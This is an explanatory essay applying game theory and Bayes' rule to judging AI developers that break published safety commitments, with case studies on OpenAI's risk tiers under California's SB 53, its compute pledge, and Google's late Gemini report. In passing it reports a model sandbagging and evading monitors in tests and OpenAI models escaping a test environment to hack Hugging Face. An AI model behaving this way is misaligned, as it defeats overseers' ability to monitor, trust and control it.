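# How to revise beliefs about an AI developer that breaks a published commitment

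## Commitments, types and beliefs

Companies that build advanced AI systems often publish safety commitments, which are statements of what they will or will not do with their systems. Under the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), for instance, companies agreed to have people inside and outside the firm attack their models to find ways they could be misused. Other commitments concern timing, such as a promise not to release a model until some protection is ready.

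An AI developer commits a breach when it acts contrary to a published commitment that is in force at the time. Rivals and regulators then have to infer whether the company meant the promise and ran into trouble or never cared about it, because the two cases call for different treatment. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, has a standard account of such inferences. For moves that nobody expected, the usual rule is sequential equilibrium, which the economists David Kreps and Robert Wilson introduced in 1982. It is much less clear whether that rule is a sound guide to interpreting a broken safety promise.

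### Who promises and who watches

The developer writes the commitment and later acts. It alone knows its aims, its costs and how good its safety work really is. A rival developer reads the commitment, sees the developer's public conduct, and has to decide whether to keep honouring its own promises. The regulator sees roughly what the rival sees, though it may also have some powers of inspection, and it can limit what the developer does.

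Observers could rely more on a contract than on a published commitment. A contract names its parties, and either can go to court if the other defaults. A published commitment usually has no counterparty, and the developer chooses the wording and can often change it later. The companies that made the White House commitments intended them to last only until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) treats commitments as a way to overcome the incentive to renege, and lists contracts among the devices for making them, along with reputation, delegation and hardware. Of these, published safety commitments rely mostly on reputation.

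The line between the two is not perfectly sharp. The law firm Kelley Drye argued in *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't Just Voluntary* (2023) that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, could enforce the promises that the White House had just announced. The FTC has taken a similar position on privacy. According to the legal blog Inside Privacy, the agency stated that companies selling access to AI models must keep their privacy promises to customers, however and wherever they made them. But that statement is not legally binding, and a promise to a paying customer about data differs considerably from a public promise about when to release a model. For most safety commitments, it is safer to assume that the main penalty for a breach is how observers choose to respond.

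### A promise to hold back a model

Suppose a developer has promised to hold back a new model until a safeguard is ready. A developer's *type* is the set of lasting, privately known features (aims, costs, competence) that determine how it acts. This developer could be one of two types. A careful developer values the safeguard for its own sake, while an opportunistic one values it only for what observers do in return. The regulator cannot tell which type it faces, and assigns probability 0.7 to "careful" and 0.3 to "opportunistic". These numbers are for easy arithmetic and are not estimates for any real company. The developer then keeps or breaks the promise, and the regulator sees which it did and either leaves it alone or restricts it.

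The regulator can go wrong in two ways, with these losses:

| | Developer is careful | Developer is opportunistic |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator leaves it alone | 0 | 6 |
| Regulator restricts it | 4 | 0 |

Let the probability that the developer is careful be *p*. If the regulator leaves the developer alone, its expected loss is 6 × (1 − *p*), since the loss arises only with an opportunist. If it restricts the developer, its expected loss is 4 × *p*. Restriction therefore has the smaller expected loss when 4*p* < 6 − 6*p*, or when *p* is below 0.6. At the starting belief of 0.7, the expected loss is 1.8 from leaving the developer alone and 2.8 from restricting it, so without further evidence the regulator does nothing.

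The threshold depends only on the two losses. It equals the loss from sparing an opportunist divided by the sum of both losses, here 6/(6 + 4) = 0.6. If an unrestrained opportunist could do harm worth 36 instead of 6, the threshold would rise to 0.9, and the regulator would restrict this developer before it had broken any commitment. Two regulators who fully agree about what a breach shows can therefore respond differently if they face different losses.

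### The vocabulary of the game

A developer that has made a commitment and the people judging it are in a signalling game. *Signaling Games* (Sobel, 2007) defines the basic form as a game between two players in which one has private information and moves first, and the other sees the move and responds. The textbook case in *Signalling* (Kreps and Sobel, 1994) is the sale of a used car. The seller knows whether the car is good, and the buyer, who does not, may learn something from the length of the warranty offered. Here the developer corresponds to the seller, and its conduct after the promise corresponds to the warranty.

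A *strategy* is a plan that covers every situation in which the player might have to act. The developer's strategy sets out what each type of developer would do. For example, a careful developer keeps the promise and an opportunistic one breaks it half the time. The regulator's strategy sets out a response to each thing it might see, such as leaving the developer alone after a kept promise and restricting it after a breach.

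An *information set* is a point at which a player must act without knowing which of several histories has occurred. The regulator is at one when it learns of a breach, because either a careful developer or an opportunistic one could have committed it. Rasmusen (2005), in *Dynamic Games with Incomplete Information*, draws such games with an opening move by "Nature", a chance device that picks the first player's type without revealing it to the second.

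Strategies form an *equilibrium* when no player could do better by changing only its own strategy. Suppose both types of developer keep the promise, and the regulator would restrict only a developer that breaks it. If the opportunist would lose more from restriction than it would gain from an early release, it has no reason to break the promise. The regulator's belief is still 0.7, so it has no reason to restrict a developer that kept the promise.

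That equilibrium is *pooling*, meaning that all types act alike. The act is therefore uninformative, and a regulator that sees the promise kept still puts the probability that the developer is careful at 0.7. In a *separating* equilibrium, the types act differently, so the act reveals the developer's type. If the opportunist gained more from an early release than it lost from restriction, it would break the promise while the careful developer kept it, and a breach would identify the opportunist with certainty. Many cases fall in between. If a careful developer always keeps the promise and an opportunist keeps it half the time, a kept promise raises the probability that the developer is careful from 0.7 to 0.7/(0.7 + 0.15), or about 0.82.

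An event is *on-path* if it has positive probability when everyone follows the equilibrium strategies, and *off-path* if it has zero probability. A breach is on-path in the separating equilibrium, because the opportunist breaks the promise, and off-path in the pooling equilibrium just described, because nobody does.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

The probability that an observer gives to a type before the evidence is the prior, and the probability afterwards is the posterior. Bayes' rule connects them. In its ordinary form,

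P(careful | breach) = P(breach | careful) × P(careful) / P(breach),

where the bar means "given". The same formula holds for the opportunistic type, with the same denominator. Dividing one by the other makes P(breach) cancel, and leaves

P(careful | breach) / P(opportunistic | breach) = [P(breach | careful) / P(breach | opportunistic)] × [P(careful) / P(opportunistic)].

The posterior odds equal the prior odds times the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence under one type divided by its probability under the other. The evidence affects the posterior odds only through this ratio.

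Evidence can count against the developer and still be too weak to justify acting on it. The regulator starts at odds of 7 to 3 in favour of "careful", and its threshold of 0.6 corresponds to odds of 3 to 2. Evidence that is twice as probable from an opportunist as from a careful developer halves the odds to 7 to 6, a probability of about 0.54, so the regulator restricts the developer. Evidence that is only one and a half times as probable from an opportunist lowers the odds to 14 to 9, a probability of about 0.61, so the regulator leaves the developer alone. The break-even point is evidence about 1.56 times as probable from an opportunist as from a careful developer.

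Odds also help when observers disagree. The standard model assumes one prior that everybody knows, which is rarely true of companies and governments. Suppose the rival developer had started at even odds. The evidence that took the regulator to 0.54 would take the rival to odds of 1 to 2, or a probability of 0.33. The two interpret the evidence in the same way and differ only in their priors.

### What publishing the promise conveyed

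The 0.7 is the regulator's belief after the developer published its promise and before the developer acted on it. Careful developers and opportunists both prefer to be left alone, so if a published promise makes that more likely, both types will publish one. The likelihood ratio of publication is then 1, and the promise itself doesn't change the odds.

Economists call this kind of message cheap talk. *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry* (Farrell, 1987) uses the term for "costless, nonbinding, nonverifiable communication". In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) use the example of a job applicant to show when such talk is informative. An employer wants to place the applicant in a demanding or an undemanding job according to her ability. If an applicant of low ability would be miserable in the demanding job, she has no reason to overstate her ability, and the employer can believe her. But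 if she wants the demanding job whatever her ability, because it pays better, she will always claim high ability and the claim carries no information. Sobel states the general result that when every type of sender ranks the receiver's possible responses in the same order, costless messages cannot change the response in equilibrium.

The developer is like the applicant who wants the better-paid job regardless. For settings in between, Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, found that in one sense the receiver learns more from messages when the two parties' preferences are closer, though the sender still reports only a range in which the truth lies. A careful developer that wanted the regulator to step in if its safeguard proved weak would have some reason to be frank about it. But an opportunist has nothing to fear from copying a bare promise to wait.

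A cost that falls more heavily on the opportunist would have separated the types. Spence (1973) showed how this works for education in *Job Market Signaling*. In his example, less productive workers are worth 1 to an employer and more productive workers 2, and a level *y* of schooling costs the first group *y* and the second *y*/2. If the employer pays 2 to anyone who reaches some level *y*\* and 1 to everyone else, the less productive stay away when 2 − *y*\* is less than 1, and the more productive enrol when 2 − *y*\*/2 is more than 1. Any *y*\* between 1 and 2 therefore separates the two groups perfectly, even though schooling in the example makes nobody more productive.

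The developer's equivalent would be something like giving an outside auditor control over the release date. A careful developer loses little by this, since it meant to wait anyway, while an opportunist gives up the early release it hoped for. The step separates the types if being left alone is worth more than what the careful developer gives up and less than what the opportunist gives up. A promise posted on a website doesn't separate them, because either type can post one while giving up almost nothing.

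Despite the cheap-talk result, publishing a commitment may carry a little information. If breaches are punished, some opportunists who expect to break a promise may prefer to publish nothing. Spence noted that signalling costs stand in for the reputations that more prominent actors can acquire, and AI developers are few and prominent, and they are repeat players. Farrell and Rabin also remark that people seem to lie less than game theory suggests they should. However, Rosenstock (2023) argues in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* that statements of ethical commitment cannot by themselves signal ethical intent, because they would have to go together reliably with ethical conduct. This argument is conceptual and offers no empirical evidence, but it supports the same conclusion as the cheap-talk result. A regulator would do well to give the publication little weight and wait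 to see how the developer behaves.

### Whether the observer had allowed for a breach

How to read the conduct depends on what the observer believed beforehand: did its model give the breach positive probability, or none?

If at least one type might have broken the promise, Bayes' rule applies and the observer's task is to set the likelihoods. If both types were certain to keep the promise in the observer's model, the likelihood ratio is zero divided by zero. Rasmusen gives the example of a firm that is certain to enter a market in equilibrium but stays out. The rival's belief about that firm is undefined, because Bayes' rule would divide by the probability of staying out, which is zero. Sobel explains that in a simple signalling game, sequential equilibrium permits any belief after such a move and requires only that the response be optimal given that belief.

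The regulator's belief after a breach matters even though no breach occurs in the pooling equilibrium. The opportunist keeps its promise because it expects restriction after a breach, and restriction is the regulator's best response only if a breach would push its belief below 0.6. If the belief would instead stay at 0.7, the regulator would not restrict a developer that broke its promise, the opportunist would have no reason to wait, and the equilibrium would no longer hold.

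Few regulators would explicitly assign zero probability to a breach. A regulator does so implicitly when it plans for the date the safeguard will be ready but not for a release without it. A regulator that had planned for such a release, or had asked its staff how likely a breach was, had given a breach some probability and can update in the ordinary way.

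## Establishing whether a commitment was broken, and in what way

An observer first has to find out what the developer promised and what it did, because updating on a breach that never happened leads to a wrong belief even if the arithmetic is correct. Suppose the regulator in the running example restricts the developer after an apparent breach, but the developer had only used an exception written into its original promise, and a careful developer would have been just as likely to use it. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so the regulator should have kept its belief at 0.7 and not restricted the developer.

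### From the wording to the conduct

The relevant text is the version in force on the date of the conduct. Developers revise their safety policies, so the copy on a company's website may be newer than the release in question. California law now helps a little. The state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect at the start of 2026 and applies to developers of the largest AI models. *California SB 53* (2025) requires a large developer that makes a material change to its safety framework to publish the new version, with a justification, within 30 days. The version on the website may therefore be out of date for up to a month, so an observer needs to know both when the developer made a change and when it announced it.

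In the right version of the document, the observer has to separate promises from goals and recommendations. "We will not release the model before an outside audit" is a promise. "We aim to finish an audit before release" is a goal, which a developer can miss without breaking a promise. "Developers should seek outside audits" is a recommendation, which doesn't commit any developer to an audit.

Many safety frameworks make few specific promises. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ran from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%, and many elements were missing or under-specified. A low score is not evidence of a breach, because the study graded only what companies wrote. But a company can hardly violate a framework that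 specifies very little, so conduct that would breach a precise framework tends to lead to arguments about what a vague one means.

A commitment may also have conditions. Some are open-ended, such as "where feasible", and others are escape clauses, which state in advance when the commitment stops applying. Anyone can check a condition such as whether a rival has released a similar model, but if the developer alone judges what is feasible, the commitment constrains it much less.

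The observer then establishes what the developer did and when, which can be difficult because "release" has several meanings. SB 53 counts a model as deployed when the developer makes it available to a third party, unless it does so mainly to develop or evaluate the model. That exception may cover a preview for outside testers, but probably not one for paying customers.

Last, the observer notes who reported the event and how the developer replied. A former employee may have seen the conduct directly. An outside group has often inferred the conduct after failing to find a document, but a missing document doesn't show that the developer skipped the work. The reply helps narrow the question, because the developer can deny the facts, dispute the reading of the commitment, or admit the breach and give a reason. Each answer calls for different evidence.

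### Six events that people call a broken promise

Six different events can lead to the same complaint, "they broke their promise". The table describes each one for the developer that promised to hold back its model until a safeguard was ready.

| Event | What happens | Bears mainly on |
|---|---|---|
| Plain breach | The safeguard is not ready, the promise still stands, and the developer releases the model | Aims |
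| Missed deadline | The developer also promised to finish the safeguard by June, finishes it in August, and holds the model back until then | Competence |
| Revision before the triggering event | In May the developer announces that it will no longer wait, and in June it releases the model | Aims, but less than a plain breach |
| Use of an escape clause | The promise lapses if a rival releases a similar model without the safeguard, and a rival does so | Neither |
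| Disputed reading | The developer thinks "ready" means passing its own tests, and critics think it means passing an outside audit | Neither, until someone settles the meaning |
| Failure despite effort | The developer waits, tests the safeguard and releases the model, and the safeguard fails because of a flaw that the tests missed | Competence |

A missed deadline and a failure despite effort can both be breaches, because the developer did not do what it committed to do. But they are weak evidence of whether the developer is careful or opportunistic. Those two types differ in their aims, and a careful developer with weak engineers will also finish late and miss flaws. A regulator may have good reason to worry about such a developer, but it should not move its estimate of the developer's aims far from 0.7.

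Details can shift an event from one row to another. If a developer owes a safety report on the day of release and publishes it a month late, the delay is evidence of its priorities as well as of poor planning, because the developer chose the release date and could have waited. Revising a commitment is more honest than breaching it, since observers learn of the change in time to respond. Anthropic announced a change of this kind to its safety policy in 2026. But a revision that a developer publishes the evening before the release gives observers almost no more time than a breach would.

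The entry for escape clauses applies only if the clause's condition came about independently of the developer. If the developer provoked its rival into an early release, or alone decided whether the rival's model was "similar", it made a choice that is relevant to judging its aims. A developer's claim that it tried to keep a commitment needs evidence from before the failure, such as test records or a budget, because any developer can say afterwards that it tried.

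### OpenAI's missing risk tiers

A dispute over SB 53 shows how much work it can take to classify one event. The law requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for catastrophic risks, so a developer that departs from its framework breaks the law as well as its own commitment. The state's Attorney General enforces the law, according to a California Legislature analysis. "Large" means annual revenue above $500 million, and the law covers models that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. It leaves the framework's content largely to the company. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes a design that trusts developers to choose their own risk practices, since they hold much of the expertise, and lets government bodies check their claims.

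The law also requires a report on each new model by the day of deployment. The report must summarise the catastrophic-risk assessments that the developer carried out under its framework, and their results. A system card, the safety document that many developers publish with a model, can serve as the report.

OpenAI (2026) published its framework for this purpose on 28 May. In September, Nolan and Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, had accused OpenAI of breaking the law at least three times that year. OpenAI had released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September without publishing a risk tier for any of them. OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance and that an older document, its Preparedness Framework,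 remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. It had published assessments of the models under the older document.

OpenAI's reply carries some legal risk if it is false, because SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about compliance. Nolan and Forlini put the penalty at up to $1 million per violation. But the law exempts statements that are reasonable and made in good faith, so a company with an arguable reading of its own framework risks little by saying that it complies.

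All three releases came after 28 May, so the May text governs them unless OpenAI changed it in between. Nolan and Forlini summarise the framework as a commitment to assign every new model a tier from one to three in each of four risk categories, with set mitigations for each tier, but OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is looser. It says OpenAI estimates risks with tiers "where appropriate and practicable". It describes three tiers each for cyber offence, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and for loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct or shut down a model. For harmful manipulation it sets out no tiers and calls its approach exploratory. It also calls the loss-of-control tiers exploratory, except those that concern AI self-improvement. It promises "appropriate" mitigations that fit the model's capability but does not list measures for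 each tier, and it does not expressly promise to publish a tier.

Other passages support the Midas Project. OpenAI wrote, without qualification, that it reviews the tiers for each risk category when it decides whether to accept the remaining risk. It also wrote that it documents its assessment results in a model report, which it identified as the report California requires. If OpenAI did review the tiers, the outcome seems to be a result that it must by law summarise publicly, and if it did not, it seems to have departed from its own procedure. OpenAI could argue that the words "where appropriate and practicable" apply to all use of the tiers, or that an assessment under the Preparedness Framework serves the same purpose. But OpenAI designated the new document, not the Preparedness Framework, as its framework under the California law.

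How much information is actually missing differs by category. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) rates the model "Critical" for cybersecurity under the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI explains that Astra, with the right tools and access, can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. That description is very close to the top cyber tier in the newer framework, so readers can work out the tier themselves.

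A reader can't do this for loss of control. According to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework includes no assessment of that risk. The middle tier in the newer framework requires, among other things, that a model can reliably evade detection, including by monitors that read its chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers). OpenAI reports in the system card that in adversarial tests Astra stayed undetected when it deliberately underperformed, and that it could sometimes evade internal monitors during sabotage tasks. A tier would record a judgement on whether this amounts to reliable evasion. Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI* reports the group's complaint that without a stated tier, outsiders cannot tell whether Astra's safeguards are the ones the framework demands. The complaint is fair about disclosure but weaker about the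 safeguards themselves, because the framework does not tie particular safeguards to particular tiers.

Three things could have happened at OpenAI. It may have assigned tiers and kept them private, which would leave a question about what its public reports had to contain. It may have assessed the risks without using tiers, in which case whether it broke the commitment depends on the phrase "where appropriate and practicable". Or it may never have assessed loss of control under the framework, which would be close to a plain breach. The model report for each release would help greatly in telling these apart. So would the written justification that OpenAI prepares under the framework when it judges a model's risks acceptable, and any recommendation from its internal Safety Advisory Group. The framework's changelog would show whether the wording had changed. SB 53 also requires large developers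 to send summaries of their assessments of risk from internal use to the state, but it exempts these summaries from public-records requests, so the regulator can learn things from them that a rival cannot.

No public ruling on the tiers appears to have followed by mid-November 2026. The Astra system card's change log, which runs to 29 September, has no entry adding them. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, but according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*, the suit concerns cyberattacks by OpenAI's models and rests on consumer-protection and public-nuisance law.

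On this evidence, the dispute is over how to read the commitment. In its quoted replies, OpenAI does not claim that it published tiers, so the argument is about whether it had to. The same question applies to all three releases, so treating them as three strikes would count one disagreement three times. If OpenAI's reading is right, none of them was a breach on this ground, and if the Midas Project's reading is right, probably all of them were.

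The two sides had already disagreed in much the same way in February. Fortune (2026) reported that the Midas Project alleged OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model with "high" cyber risk, without the safeguards against misaligned behaviour that the Preparedness Framework required. OpenAI rejected that reading, although it conceded that its wording was "ambiguous". According to Capital, OpenAI argued that the extra safeguards applied only when high cyber risk came together with long-range autonomy, which the model lacked. OpenAI had tried to clarify the wording in the safety report released with the model. Because the clarification came with the release and not before it, it does not count as a revision, and an observer has to judge OpenAI's reading against the original wording.

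### The compute pledge and the late Gemini report

With the risk tiers, outsiders could see what OpenAI published and argued about what it had promised. Its pledge of computing power was clearer, but outsiders could not see whether OpenAI kept it. In July 2023 OpenAI announced that it would dedicate 20% of the compute it had secured to date, over the next four years, to superalignment, its research on controlling AI systems much more capable than people. People often shorten this to "20% of its compute", a much larger promise. If OpenAI's computing power grew tenfold, 20% of the 2023 amount would be only 2% of the new total.

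OpenAI disbanded the superalignment team in May 2024. Jan Leike, who had led it with Ilya Sutskever, wrote when he left that the team had sometimes struggled for compute. His first-hand account suggests that the work had low priority, which is evidence about OpenAI's aims. It does not establish a breach, because more than three years of the four-year commitment remained and OpenAI could have given the compute to similar research elsewhere in the company. Only OpenAI's internal allocation records could show how much compute it provided.

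Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 under the label "experimental" and published a first safety report some weeks later. Under the White House commitments of 2023, Google had promised to publish reports on all significant new public releases, but those commitments set no deadline. To call the delay a breach, a critic has to infer, reasonably, that a report should arrive with the release. Google's label also raises the question of whether an experimental version counts. The delay is closest to a missed deadline, though it is also a little evidence about Google's priorities, since Google chose the launch date. SB 53 has since resolved most of this ambiguity. A large developer that deployed a new frontier model in California today and reported on it weeks later would clearly be breaking the law.

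### Headlines, old versions and assumptions

A reader who saw only the headlines about the risk tiers would know that a watchdog had accused OpenAI of breaking a law, but not that much of the case depends on the words "where appropriate and practicable". Even a careful article can mislead when it paraphrases, because summaries usually drop qualifiers first. Readers can avoid this problem by finding the sentence that the developer allegedly violated and reading the paragraph around it.

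Judging a developer by the wrong version of its commitment can make permitted conduct look like a serious violation. Under the 2023 beta version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI could deploy only models that scored "medium" or below after mitigation. That rule didn't apply to Astra, which was rated "Critical", because OpenAI had replaced the beta in April 2025, according to a copy of its notice on the reference site Longterm Wiki, and it released Astra more than a year later. The rule and the rating also measure different things, since the rule concerned the risk that remained after safeguards, while the rating describes what the model is capable of.

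Observers can also hold a developer to a rule that they only assume exists. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) recounts that in July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of an offline test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents, but Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that according to the state, the hack did not meet the law's reporting threshold, though many people would assume it did. The law defines these incidents narrowly. For example, a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and a model's deception of its developer counts only if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, considers the narrower version that the governor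 signed a mistake. He may well be right, but a regulator that thought less of OpenAI for not filing a report under SB 53 would be penalising it for neglecting a duty that, on the state's reading, it did not have.

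## Updating when either type might have broken the commitment

Suppose the regulator has established that the developer clearly broke its promise to wait for the safeguard. To update its belief, the regulator needs the probability that each type of developer would break this promise. Say it is 0.1 for a careful developer and 0.5 for an opportunistic one.

Of 1,000 developers like this one, 700 are careful and 300 are opportunistic. Seventy of the careful developers (10%) break the promise, and so do 150 of the opportunistic ones (50%). Of the 220 that break it, 70 are careful, so the probability that a developer that broke its promise is careful is 70/220, or about 0.32. Multiplying the prior odds of 7 to 3 by the likelihood ratio of 0.1/0.5 gives the same answer in odds form, 7 to 15.

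The regulator's probability that the developer is careful, 0.32, is well below its threshold of 0.6. Leaving the developer alone has an expected loss of about 4.1, and restricting it has one of about 1.3, so the regulator restricts it. Nearly a third of the developers it restricts on these grounds will be careful ones.

If the developer had kept its promise, the regulator would have become more confident in it. Among the developers that wait, 630 are careful and 150 are opportunistic, so the probability that such a developer is careful is 0.81. The posteriors after a breach and after a kept promise, weighted by the probability of each outcome (0.22 and 0.78), average 0.7, which is the prior. This is always true, so it is a useful check. If a regulator would think much worse of a developer after a breach but no better of it after a kept promise, its probabilities are inconsistent.

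### Competitive pressure

The rates of 0.1 and 0.5 assume ordinary conditions. If a rival is about to release a similar model, a developer loses more by waiting, and both types will probably break the promise more often. Rosenstock notes that one can see beneficial AI development as a collective action problem, in which even well-intentioned companies cannot afford better practices.

If heavy pressure raises the breach rates to 0.6 for careful developers and 0.9 for opportunists, 420 careful developers and 270 opportunists break the promise. The probability that a developer is careful, given a breach, is then 0.61, just above the threshold. The regulator therefore does not restrict the developer, even though the same conduct led to restriction under ordinary conditions.

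The breach is less informative because pressure has brought the ratio of the two breach rates closer to one. It multiplied the careful developer's rate by six, while the opportunist's rate, which started at 0.5, could at most double. If pressure made every developer break the promise, a breach would leave the probability of "careful" at 0.7. Keeping a promise under heavy pressure is stronger evidence that a developer is careful. Four in ten careful developers would keep it but only one in ten opportunists would, so the probability of "careful" rises to 0.90.

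Pressure that tempts only opportunists, such as an investor's offer of a large bonus for an early release, makes a breach stronger evidence that the developer isn't careful. Careful developers might then break the commitment at a rate of 0.1 and opportunists at a rate of 0.9. A breach would lower the probability of "careful" to 0.21, further than it would with no pressure.

The regulator often doesn't know how much pressure the developer was under. If heavy pressure and ordinary conditions are equally likely, each type's breach rate is the average of its two rates, which is 0.35 for a careful developer and 0.7 for an opportunist. The posterior is then 0.54, and the regulator restricts the developer. This posterior is higher than the midpoint between 0.32 and 0.61, which is about 0.46, because the breach is also evidence of heavy pressure. Developers in the example break promises about three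 times as often under heavy pressure, so a breach raises the probability of heavy pressure from 0.5 to 0.76. It would help the regulator to find out which conditions the developer faced, since 0.32 and 0.61 lie on opposite sides of its threshold.

Psychologists call this kind of inference explaining away. *Explaining Away, Augmentation, and the Assumption of Independence* (Cruz, Hahn and colleagues, 2020) illustrates it with a fever that several kinds of mosquito can transmit. A patient with the fever has reason to suspect every kind, but if she learns that an infected mosquito of one kind bit her, she has less reason to suspect the others. Similarly, either opportunism or pressure could have caused the breach. The breach alone raises the probability that the developer is opportunistic from 0.30 to 0.46. Learning that the developer was under heavy pressure then lowers it to 0.39, whereas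 learning that conditions were ordinary raises it to 0.68.

According to Cruz and colleagues, people tend to make this adjustment, but by less than the probabilities warrant. Even experienced professionals can neglect circumstances they have been shown. In *Inflated Applicants*, Swift, Moore and colleagues (2013) asked 23 admissions staff at a selective US university to choose among nine fictional applicants. The staff saw each applicant's average grade next to the average at the applicant's college, and were told that the colleges were of similar quality. They admitted 72% of the applicants from colleges that graded generously and 12% of those from colleges that graded strictly, although the two groups had done equally well relative to their classmates. Some participants may have assumed, despite the instructions, that higher grades meant a better college. But if observers of AI developers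 reason in the same way, they will blame a developer under intense competition too much and give too much credit to one that kept its promises when it had no competition.

All of this assumes that pressure is equally likely for both types. That is reasonable if the pressure came from a rival's surprise release, but less so if the developer created it, for instance by promising its investors an early launch date. Suppose that careful developers come under heavy pressure with probability 0.2 and opportunists with probability 0.8. A breach alone now lowers the probability that the developer is careful to 0.36. If the regulator then learns that the developer was under heavy pressure, the probability falls further, to 0.28, because heavy pressure is more common among opportunists. Cruz and colleagues describe the same reversal for two kinds of mosquito that rarely bite but almost always bite together.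 A regulator that already accounted for the pressure in arriving at 0.7 should not count it again.

### Reports that may be wrong

The regulator will often have only an allegation. Suppose a watchdog reports 90% of breaches, and also reports a breach in 5% of the cases in which the developer kept its promise. At the ordinary breach rates, a careful developer faces an allegation with probability

0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.135,

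and an opportunist with probability

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.475.

The posterior after an allegation is therefore 0.7 × 0.135 / (0.7 × 0.135 + 0.3 × 0.475), or about 0.40, compared with 0.32 for a confirmed breach. Even with a small false-alarm rate, a third of the allegations against careful developers are false, compared with about one in twenty against opportunists, because careful developers keep so many promises that the watchdog can misreport. The watchdog would have to be very unreliable to change the regulator's decision. At this detection rate, the posterior stays below 0.6 until the false-alarm rate reaches about 0.34.

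If the watchdog never raised a false alarm but caught only half of all breaches, an allegation would still put the probability of "careful" at 0.32, because the detection rate appears in both likelihoods and cancels. The absence of an allegation would be less reassuring than knowing the promise was kept, raising the probability to 0.75 rather than 0.81.

The detection rate cancels out only if it is the same for both types, and it may not be. Some developers disclose more than others, and journalists and nonprofits watch some more closely. Outsiders know that GPT-6 Astra could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors because OpenAI published that finding. A developer that ran no such tests, or kept the results private, would have given its critics less evidence.

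Suppose that staff at a careful developer talk freely to outsiders, so the watchdog catches 90% of its breaches, while an opportunist keeps its staff quiet and the watchdog catches 30%. The regulator cannot see this difference, and the false-alarm rate is still 5%. An allegation now has probability 0.135 for a careful developer and 0.175 for an opportunist, so the posterior probability that the developer is careful is 0.64. The regulator should leave the developer alone. If it had assumed equal scrutiny, it would have calculated 0.40 and restricted a developer that was probably careful. Repeatedly making this mistake would also give developers a reason to disclose less.

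When the regulator can see how open a developer is, it should use the detection rate for that developer. If 30% of a secretive developer's breaches come to light, whatever its type, the absence of an allegation raises the probability that it is careful from 0.70 to only 0.72. For an open developer with a detection rate of 90%, the probability rises to 0.79. Comparing companies by their number of allegations without this correction favours the secretive ones.

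### Aims and competence

Bayes' rule also shows how far a missed deadline should shift the regulator's beliefs about a developer's aims and its competence. Suppose the regulator thinks a developer is competent with probability 0.8, whatever its aims. The developer misses its June deadline for finishing the safeguard, but holds the model back until the work is done. Weak developers miss such deadlines often. Opportunists miss them only slightly more often than careful developers of the same ability, because they put a little less effort into the work. Each cell shows the prior probability of a combination of aims and competence, multiplied by the chance that such a developer misses the deadline.

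| | Competent | Weak |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.56 × 0.10 = 0.056 | 0.14 × 0.60 = 0.084 |
| Opportunistic | 0.24 × 0.12 = 0.029 | 0.06 × 0.65 = 0.039 |

The four products sum to 0.208. The "careful" row contributes 0.140, so the probability that the developer is careful falls only from 0.70 to 0.67. The "competent" column contributes 0.085, so the probability that it is competent falls from 0.80 to 0.41. An early release without the safeguard would instead lower the probability that the developer is careful. If careful developers commit this breach at a rate of 0.1 and careless ones at 0.5, regardless of skill, that probability falls from 0.70 to 0.32, while the probability that the developer is competent stays at 0.80.

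People seem to treat the two kinds of failure differently too. Haesevoets, Reinders Folmer and Van Hiel (2015), in *Is Trust for Sale?*, compared losses caused by poor skill with losses caused by dishonesty. Financial compensation helped restore trust after a failure of competence but not after a failure of integrity, and paying more than the loss added nothing in either case. They draw on an older model by Reeder and Brewer, in which people believe that anyone can perform badly at times but only dishonest people act dishonestly.

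That belief assumes that a careful developer has zero probability of breaking a commitment, so a single breach would prove that the developer is opportunistic. This is too harsh if careful developers sometimes break promises under pressure. Rosenstock also warns against reading every misleading signal as a sign of bad intentions, since a signal can differ from what the sender intended for many reasons.

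One of the experiments suggests a way to separate aims from competence. Students watched a player solve puzzles that earned money first for the player and then for a partner. Some saw the player do badly in both rounds, and others saw the player solve every puzzle in the first round but only a few in the second. In both cases the player blamed a lack of skill, but students who had seen the strong first round could tell that this was false. A regulator can similarly compare a developer's safety work with its commercial work. If the developer launches products on schedule but finishes its safeguards late, a lack of skill becomes a less convincing explanation. The comparison isn't conclusive, because safety work may be harder.

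### How the expected response changes the rates

Records of how often companies have kept similar commitments can be a guide to breach rates, but those rates also depend on what the companies expected to happen if they broke their word. As Rasmusen explains, players update their beliefs by assuming that the others are following their equilibrium strategies, but those strategies depend on beliefs, so an equilibrium has to specify strategies and beliefs together.

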